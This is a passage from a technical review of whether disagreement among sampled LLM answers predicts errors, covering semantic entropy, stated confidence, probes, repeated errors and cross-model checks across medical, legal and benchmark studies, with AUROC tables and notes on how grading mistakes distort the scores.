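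Probes also require access to hidden states, so they can't be used with models that return only text. A hospital that runs its own model could screen every question with a probe and draw ten samples only where the probe predicts high entropy. If the probe flagged 300 of 1,000 questions, the hospital would need 3,000 extra answers instead of 10,000, but it would miss any unstable answers the probe failed to flag.

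## How well disagreement predicts wrong answers

The third premise of the argument for withholding is that disagreement is more common around wrong answers than right ones. Researchers test this by grading a model's answers against a key and calculating the AUROC of the disagreement score. Published values range from 0.5, which is chance, to above 0.95. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions rather than the scoring formula.

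### The 2024 benchmark

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedical research, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they drew ten sentence-length samples per question and checked whether semantic entropy was higher when the model's answer was wrong. They compared semantic entropy with three other scores.

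| Score | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Ten samples, counting every wording separately | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the hidden states of graded answers | 0.687 |

The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. A biomedical question about the function of the STARD10 protein shows the kind of error that the score catches. The protein transfers lipids, but the samples from Llama 2 70B linked it variously to a growth pathway, cell movement and genetic recombination.

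Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the wrong answers in the test also include consistent errors, which the method cannot catch. That description is fair for confabulations, but either kind of error can harm a patient, so for a warning system, 0.790 is the actual score rather than a lower bound.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) repeats the comparison on the same five question sets with older models of about 7 billion parameters. In one set of results, semantic entropy again averages 0.79 and P(True) only 0.66. Entropy that ignores meaning averages 0.74, higher than in 2024. Grouping answers by meaning raises the score from 0.68 to 0.84 on the biomedical question set, but by only about 0.03 or less on the other four.

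### Medical questions

Eryılmaz and colleagues ran the most careful medical test. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards, and tested seven open-weight models on five sets of medical questions. They compared 12 prompting techniques, from direct answering to several rounds of verification. In a separate run, they drew ten plain samples per question and checked whether the entropy of the answers predicted errors. They report four results from this check, each based on 1,040 to 1,990 cases.

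| Question set | Task | AUROC | Accuracy gain from withholding the less certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients go next | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from withholding the same number of answers at random. By contrast, majority voting over ten samples changed accuracy by 0.15 points. Prompting did little better. Of 176 comparisons with a plain baseline, 52 were significantly better and 54 significantly worse, and the best technique added 2.9 points. The samples were clearly more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for choosing an answer by vote, although the two gains are not directly comparable because voting still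 answers every question and the filter answers half of them.

Disagreement predicted wrong answers better on some of the four sets because the models' errors were more arbitrary there. On LongHealth, self-agreement was much higher around right answers than around wrong ones. On the emergency decisions it was barely higher, so the score could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Differences between the tasks may explain this. The answer to a LongHealth question is somewhere in the record, so a model that finds it will probably give it every time, while a model that misses it has to guess. The decision to admit an emergency patient can be closely balanced, so samples can disagree even when the model's answer is right. The answer key presumably records what the hospital did, and the notes may not contain enough information to determine that. The number of possible answers also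 matters. PubMedQA questions are answered yes, no or maybe, so wrong samples have few ways to differ.

Results were somewhat better on exam questions in the 2025 women's health study. GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On a subset of 105 questions whose answers specialist doctors graded, the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity.

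Poor grading may explain some of the gap between 0.97 and the lower figure, but 0.97 may not be the true value either. It comes from a small sample of 105 questions, which may have been easier to separate than the rest. The clustering also succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the score remained informative when the clustering was incomplete.

Averages can hide large differences between medical fields. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties to ten open-weight models and three from OpenAI. They drew ten samples per question and shuffled the options each time. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech-language pathology.

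Some of this variation must be chance. GPT-4.1 got about 94% of the 106 clinical psychology questions right, so the figure of 0.95 is based on only six or seven wrong answers. To measure how well disagreement predicts errors in one department, a hospital needs enough questions to collect a reasonable number of errors, which may take several hundred if the model is accurate.

Testoni and Calixto's results also show why AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a model. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as the far larger Llama 3.1 70B, so its errors were about as easy to detect. But it answered only 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for the larger model.

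### Why filtering helped so much in radiology

Of these medical studies, *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* reports the largest gain from withholding answers. Of its 706 questions about medical images, 500 come from a benchmark split equally among type of scan, imaging plane, organ and abnormality, and the other 206 ask for a diagnosis. The stricter of its two filters withheld any answer with an entropy above 0.3, on a scale where 15 completely different samples score 1.18.

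This filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but kept only 334 of the 706 questions. For GPT-4.1, it kept 499 questions and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the study's counts for the two datasets work out to 68.3%.)

| Type of question | Questions | Accuracy on all | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 125 | 81.6% | 114 | 84.2% |
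| Imaging plane | 125 | 71.2% | 105 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 125 | 69.6% | 75 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 125 | 13.6% | 11 | 36.4% |
| Diagnosis | 206 | 34.0% | 29 | 48.3% |

The filter removed nearly all the hard questions. If it had kept the same number of each type but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%, because most of the remaining questions were easy. So about 18 points of the 24.6-point gain came from the change in the mix of questions, and only about 7 from separating right answers from wrong ones within a type.

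A hospital could have gotten most of this benefit without sampling. If GPT-4o had answered only the questions about scan type, plane and organ, it would have answered 375 questions with 74% accuracy. The same rule would have given GPT-4.1 an accuracy of 80%, well above what the filter achieved, though on fewer questions. However, the rule only works if someone already knows which question types are hard, and the entropy filter didn't need that information.

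Radiologists also don't need help naming the scan type. On the questions about abnormalities, filtering kept 31 of GPT-4.1's answers, and only three of those were right. Filtering slightly lowered the model's accuracy on these questions, from 12.8% to 9.7%.

### Legal questions

The best-known study of repeated legal questions, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), measures whether models give the same answer each time, not whether disagreement predicts wrong answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on US federal appeals in which the judges split two to one. Each question summarises the facts and both sides' arguments, then asks which party should win. They sent every question to three models 20 times at a temperature of zero, and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

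| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that match the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme show that legal answers can change from one call to the next, but they report instability and accuracy separately and do not say whether the models were wrong more often on the unstable questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on using language models to interpret the ordinary meaning of legal terms, cites their study only as evidence of instability.

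In the published totals, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 calls on 447 questions, but only 52.9% of its answers across all questions matched the court's. Even if it had been wrong in almost every call on the other 53 questions, at least 41% of its unanimous answers would have gone against the court. Agreement across 20 calls is therefore little reason to trust an answer on questions this hard.

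Some of these answers are not clearly wrong, since one judge in three disagreed with the majority. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had given the arguments different weight each time.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, including a set of 1,101 multiple-choice law questions. Disagreement between eight sampled answers predicted errors on the law questions only moderately well. Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.668 on law, compared with 0.776 on a mathematics set from the same benchmark.

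### Token probabilities

Sampling requires several answers per question, so it is worth using only if it predicts wrong answers better than signals that need one answer. Of these, the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote takes the least computation. Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy generally outperformed scores of this kind on clinical questions, and the women's health study found the same for perplexity.

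Disagreement among samples does not always predict wrong answers better than token probabilities do. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports several comparisons with Gemma 2 9B in which the token entropy of a single pass did better than semantic entropy with 16 samples. A developer who can see token probabilities should test them before adding sampling. Using both could also help, since a model may give a low probability to an answer that all its samples repeat, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out.

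Token probabilities are harder to interpret in models that reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines six signals to predict whether an answer is right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off but lowered it when reasoning was on, probably because the reasoning had already settled the answer before the model wrote it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a higher probability lowered the predicted chance in both modes.

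The length of a model's reasoning can also help predict whether its answer is wrong. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model posed to itself and the uses of the word "Wait". For two reasoning models, a simple formula fitted to these counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy, using only a single answer. Althoubi's results suggest that most of the predictive power comes from length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 on a set of mathematics problems, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length is also unreliable on new material. Its AUROC dropped by between 0.08 and 0.22 when Althoubi moved from the original problems to other question sets, while agreement between samples held up better.

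### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2024 that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and suggested that it might become more competitive. Del and colleagues' results for reasoning models support this suggestion. They had models give each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, then averaged the confidence over the samples that supported the majority answer. They compared this score with the majority share and with the simple average of the score and the share.

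| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science (8 tasks) | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities (6 tasks) | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| *Health alone* | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| *Law alone* | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

On average, combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples did better than using either signal alone over eight. This is likely because two samples can only give a majority share of 1 (they agree) or 0.5 (they don't), so many questions tie. Stated confidence breaks the ties. When two samples agree, for example, the combined score is 0.95 if the model reports 90% confidence and 0.80 if it reports 60%. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals are least correlated when there are few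 samples, which is when each adds the most to the other.

Law is an important exception. On the law questions, stated confidence predicted wrong answers barely better than chance, and adding it to two samples gave a lower AUROC than eight samples without it. This would be easy to miss in the averages.

Two other studies are less favourable to stated confidence. Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy was a better guide than stated confidence on clinical questions, though most of their models did not reason at length. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found that none was clearly best. The model gave its confidence in a usable format on only 39 of the questions.

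Adding still more signals may not help. Althoubi's six-signal formula did no better than agreement alone on question sets it was not fitted to. None of the signals Althoubi tested was a percentage stated by the model, which may explain why Del and colleagues saw a gain and Althoubi did not.

### Models trained to abstain

A developer can train the model to say when it does not know, instead of checking its answers from outside. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to do this. The model gained points for a right answer, lost points for a wrong one and scored zero for "IDK". The researchers also trained a second copy of the model as a selector, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right.

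| Method, on 2,000 trivia questions | Share answered | Share wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with an instruction to abstain when unsure | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Four versions trained to abstain | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% |
| Filter using the original model's P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The trained versions made far fewer mistakes than the original model, mainly by answering fewer questions. The differences between the four training recipes were inconclusive because they changed from one training run to the next. The selector did best, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779 for P(True). But on questions from Google searches, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong.

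This test did not include sampling, so it cannot show whether a trained model is a better basis for abstaining than disagreement. Comparing the selector's 0.852 with an AUROC for semantic entropy from another study would not show this either, because the models and questions differ. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same answers.

### Reasoning models and the newest systems

Reasoning appears to make disagreement slightly less informative. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using three sets of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it on the problems used to develop the signals, and 0.805 and 0.869 on the other four sets. The larger model showed the same pattern. Del and colleagues also found agreement less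 predictive when one of their models, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned at length. One cause is that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

Agreement is only modestly better at identifying wrong answers when the models answer without reasoning. Althoubi found an improvement on only three of the five question sets. Switching reasoning off to get a better warning would usually not be worthwhile, since the models made many more mistakes without it.

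Ding's study gives a more worrying result for a commercial model. Members of a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Agreement was weakly related to correctness for every model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often on the same questions, but it was about as accurate, so the larger model's extra agreement was not evidence that its answers were more reliable. In a separate comparison, the error rate among mini's high-agreement cases fell to 28% when it wrote out its reasoning.

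Ding then tried three Claude models on 48 of the GPQA questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. But Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the questions right overall, well below what developers usually report for such models on GPQA, so the choice of questions, the prompts or mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the apparent errors. The error rates are also a poor guide to ordinary questions, where a model is right far more often.

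There appears to be no published test of how well disagreement predicts error in current frontier models, including GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models or commercial models at least one generation old.

A developer who uses one of the newest models will have to measure the AUROC on questions from the intended service. This is harder with a more accurate model because the AUROC estimate depends on fewer errors. In a test of 300 questions, a model that is right 60% of the time makes 120 errors, while one that is right 95% of the time makes only 15.

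### How grading mistakes distort AUROC

An AUROC is reliable only if the answers are labelled accurately. Grading by exact match rejects right answers that are worded differently from the key. Terven and colleagues had one annotator, with help from ChatGPT, review 150 responses from their test. Exact matching had marked 62 of them as errors, but the annotator judged 40 of those to be right, 19 wrong and three unclear. The review shows that right answers are marked wrong often enough to matter, though the two-thirds rate may not hold for all the recorded errors because the sample deliberately mixed different kinds of case.

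Answer keys written by experts contain mistakes too. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a set of 1,500 questions based on patient records, three doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology each checked the same 100 answers. Their combined verdict was that 96 were correct, one was wrong and three were uncertain. The three doctors all gave the same verdict on 90 of the answers.

An error rate of one or two per cent in the answer key is harmless when the model is weak, but it can ruin the measurement when the model is strong. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and the true AUROC is 0.85. When the model answers one of those 20 questions correctly, the answer counts as wrong, even though the samples agree as closely as they do for any other right answer.

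| | Model right on 60% | Model right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 400 | 50 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 12 | 19 |
| False errors as a share of all marked errors | 3% | 28% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.84 | 0.75 |

So AUROC may fall from one generation of models to the next because the models have become accurate enough for errors in the answer key to lower it noticeably, even if disagreement is as useful as before. Ding found a few GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered against the key. Testoni and Calixto's speech-language pathology questions may have a faulty key too. GPT-4.1 got 31% of them right, compared with at least 87% in every other specialty, and all ten open-weight models did about as badly on them. A faulty key would explain both the low scores and an AUROC of 0.50, though the questions might instead be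 very hard.

Grading can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose the software uses exact match both to group samples and to grade answers. If a model gives the right drug target in five different wordings, the software measures high disagreement and marks the answer wrong. The test then counts the disagreement as a successful warning, even though the answer was right. Answer length can have a similar effect. Althoubi cites Santilli and colleagues (2025), who showed that if a grader tends to mark long answers wrong and the uncertainty score tends to rise with length, the score looks better because it predicts the grader's mistakes.

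Even with perfect labels, the measured AUROC depends on which answer is graded. Hoche and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy with their trained comparison model across 18 combinations of model and question set. The average AUROC was 0.726 when they graded the greedy answer and 0.761 when they graded the majority answer. A developer should grade whichever answer users will see.

Multiple-choice questions also put a ceiling on AUROC, because a model sometimes guesses right, and no score based on its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out the ceiling for a model that either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is $a$ and a blind guess succeeds with probability $c$, the share of questions it knows is

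$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

At best, every answer that the model knows has less disagreement than every wrong answer, while a lucky guess has less disagreement than a wrong one only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right. With four options, this means that it could reliably answer about 18% of them and that more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Against its ceiling of 0.735, its AUROC of 0.605 looks less like a complete failure. For a yes-or-no question on which a model is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 0.79. An AUROC of 0.75 would be close to that ceiling but unremarkable on free-text questions, so a hospital should not compare figures from the two formats directly.

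An expert can check for bad labels, but the choice of which ones to check can introduce a new bias. The most suspicious cases are those in which all the samples agree but the answer is marked wrong against the key. If the expert reviews only those, every correction will raise the AUROC, while the grading mistakes that inflate it will remain. It is better to choose cases at random from both the answers marked right and those marked wrong, and to hide the disagreement scores from the expert.

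## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

The main objection to the third premise is that agreement between samples shows only that a model is stable, not that it is right. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. A woman who is 28 weeks pregnant has a fever and painful joints, and the hospital tests her for Lyme disease. Shuffling the answer options changed Llama 3 8B's answer, so a disagreement score would have flagged it. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A system that checks only for disagreement would have shown that answer. No threshold can separate such an error from the most reliable right answers, because they get the same score.

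### Why a model repeats a mistake

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training adds, but it does not test either explanation. Other studies offer some evidence for these causes and a few others.

**Misconceptions.** If most of a model's training text repeats a myth, the myth is the most likely answer, and drawing more samples just repeats it. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular myths, stayed the same when the prompt changed, while far more of the answers on Med-HALT varied.

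A model that has never read a court ruling may well state the old rule in every sample. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Only one correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 ruling, probably because the ruling was too recent for the models' training data.

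**Reasoning faults.** All 15 models also missed a question whose right answer was "both" and another whose right answer was "none". Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. This tendency would affect every sample. Writing out the reasoning does not necessarily help, because Althoubi found that it makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a misleading passage that names the previous holder of an office when the user wants to know the current one. If a system retrieves that passage once and adds it to every prompt, all the samples can copy the wrong name.

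The Lyme disease example with the two Llama models suggests that instruction training can make a wrong answer more stable, although one question is weak evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code was less varied than its training code. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this, and the problem was worse in models trained on human preferences.

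### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a repeated error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same as the greedy answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

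The number of wrong answers that every sample repeats depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 at temperature 1 and the right one otherwise. All 15 samples would repeat the wrong answer 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 96% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues labelled as repeated would therefore have varied across samples at temperature 1.

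They then measured how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
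| The same probe combined with one on another model | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

Part of the gap for semantic entropy follows from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors because their samples agreed, so a score based on disagreement had almost nothing to detect. If every repeated error has an entropy of zero, it ties with the right answers that also have zero and scores below the rest. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with unanimous samples, or 0.45 if that share is 90%. (The few values above 0.5 are possible presumably because the entropy came from a separate draw of ten samples.)

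The probe also did worse on repeated errors in every comparison, though it remained well above chance. Its lower performance is better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because the probe reads the model's hidden states and does not depend on disagreement among samples.

The trend with model size can lower the AUROC of a disagreement score even while a model improves. If $r$ is the share of errors that are repeated, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

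$$\text{AUROC} = r\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{varying}}$$

If disagreement between samples has an AUROC of 0.45 for detecting repeated errors and 0.90 for varying ones, its overall AUROC is 0.79 for a small model that makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones. For a larger model that makes only 10 varying errors but the same 10 repeated ones, the overall AUROC is 0.68. The larger model makes half as many errors, but disagreement is worse at detecting them.

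### Testing agreement across prompts

Repeating one prompt may make an answer look more stable than it is. Ganesh and colleagues therefore changed the prompt instead of the random draw. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases in which different prompts give different answers to the same question, even if overall accuracy barely changes. Their measure for a whole question set, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions on which at least two prompts disagree. If $G(p_i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $x_k$ under prompt $p_i$, then for $n$ questions

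$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\,\mathbf{1}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\right]$$

For each question, they measure the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They call the question prompt-agnostic if this probability is at least 0.8 and prompt-sensitive otherwise. If nine of ten prompts give the same answer, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, which is exactly 0.8. A prompt-agnostic error is close to a repeated error, but it persists when the prompt changes and allows an occasional different answer.

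The study covered 16 older open-weight models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On Med-HALT, shuffling the options changed each model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, but most of the larger models changed their answers on at least half of the questions. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35%, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of questions and Llama 3 on 31%. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would not learn that Llama 3's mistakes are harder to detect by asking again.

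The ambiguity figures need careful interpretation because one odd answer is enough to count a question as ambiguous. Testing more prompts can therefore raise the total but never lower it.

Ganesh and colleagues also conclude that common detectors track consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three question sets. For each of 16 models, they averaged each detector's scores separately for right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed across the models. They did the same for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 tests for consistency but only six of the 12 for correctness.

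Half the tests did find a difference, so "rather than correctness" is too strong. The tests also compare averages across models, so they don't measure how well a detector sorts individual answers, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may predict more than these tests show. But none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors are prompt-agnostic. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues and suggests that a disagreement score predicts error only to the extent that a model's errors vary.

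### Errors that build up in long answers

A model writing a long answer treats its earlier sentences as given. If it begins by putting a drug in the wrong class, it may go on to list that class's side effects with confidence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that such errors compound, that they compound more in larger models, and that semantic entropy misses the later ones. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

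In answers by Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Harder parts of a topic could produce the same pattern, but Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which a stronger model monitored the writing and adjusted the weaker model's token probabilities where the two diverged. This removed between 35% and 74% of the later unsupported claims, which is good evidence that one error helps cause the next.

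The claim about larger models concerns the relative rise in errors from the start of an answer to the end. On one set of open-ended prompts, the unsupported share rose by 153% for the largest Qwen3 model, from 11% to roughly 28%, and by 14% for the smallest, from 63% to roughly 72%. The largest model was still far more reliable at the end of its answers.

The evidence that semantic entropy misses later errors is the weakest. Unsupported claims that followed another error had about 30% lower entropy on average than those that began a run of errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.17 and 0.26. However, Chakrabarti did not include supported claims in this comparison. A score of 0.17 would still stand out if supported claims late in an answer averaged 0.05, but it would be useless there if they also averaged 0.17. Chakrabarti does not claim to show that other detectors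 work better and leaves a direct comparison open.

As with hidden reasoning, each sample should start from the original question so that it does not repeat earlier mistakes. Software that turns claims into separate questions should also avoid including those mistakes in the questions. For example, "What are the side effects of this statin?" repeats an error if the drug is not a statin.

### Comparing models from different developers

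A second model may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine disagreement within a model and between models in one score. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the samples from the model being checked, $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ the samples from another model $i$, and $s$ the similarity of two answers. With $m$ other models,

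$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad TU = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r^{(i)}_j)$$

$$EU = TU - AU$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average difference between a model's own samples, which is the degree score of Lin and colleagues. Total uncertainty (TU) is the average difference between the model's samples and those of the other models. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the part of TU that AU does not explain.

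Suppose a model answers G12D to the sotorasib question every time. Of four other models, three always answer G12C and one always answers G12D. AU is 0, so sampling the first model alone would not reveal the error, but TU and EU are both 0.75. If all four other models had always answered G12D, all three scores would be 0. TU and EU would also be 0.75 if the first model were right and three of the others were wrong, so a high TU does not show which model is wrong.

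Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed TU from two samples from each model and AU from ten samples from a single model. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using TU instead of AU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

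Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where repeated errors would appear, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The other models therefore added information where the model's own samples provided little.

The effect on the accuracy of the answers shown was smaller. The table gives the accuracy after withholding the 20% of answers with the highest scores.

| Task | AU | TU |
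|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| German-to-English translation | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (popular myths) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The drop on TruthfulQA matters because popular myths are a likely source of repeated errors. TU did slightly better than AU on that set when averaged over all thresholds, so the drop may be partly chance. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the limited gains to questions with several valid answers, on which models can differ without any being wrong, but gains would also be limited if the models had learned the same myth. They do warn that TU can understate uncertainty if the models share training data or biases.

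Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than several more complex selection methods.

Tan and colleagues use a second model without needing extra samples. The second model reads the first one's answer, and a probe, a small classifier trained on graded answers, uses the second model's hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen itself had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. Since the Llama probe alone did almost as well as the combination, a developer who rents a model that returns only text could run an open-weight model alongside it to check the answers.

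### When to call the second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, reduce the computation a second model requires by calling it for only some questions. Their system draws ten samples from the main model and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the answer if disagreement is very low and rejects it if disagreement is very high. Otherwise, it draws ten samples from the second model and accepts the answer if the two models agree closely enough.

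The researchers first tested whether a better formula could make the second model unnecessary. They trained a neural network on graded answers to predict errors as well as possible from the similarities between one model's samples. It did little better than the best existing scores, so a better formula would probably improve detection only slightly. Adding a second model's samples raised the limit on how well errors could be predicted, even when the second model was weaker.

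With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10 on three question sets. Getting 95% of that gain required calling the second model for 72% to 87% of questions, so the reduction in calls was modest.

Hamidieh and colleagues point out a more serious flaw in how the rule handles repeated errors. When every sample repeats the same wrong answer, disagreement is very low, so the system accepts the answer without consulting the second model.

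To catch repeated errors, a system should consult a second model when the first model's samples agree, since it will withhold the answer anyway when they disagree. If a hospital draws five samples for each of 1,000 questions and withholds 200 answers, asking a second model once about each of the remaining 800 adds 800 calls to the original 5,000. If that is too expensive, the hospital could check only the questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

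### How often models share a mistake

All of this depends on how often two models make the same mistake, and the published figures seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

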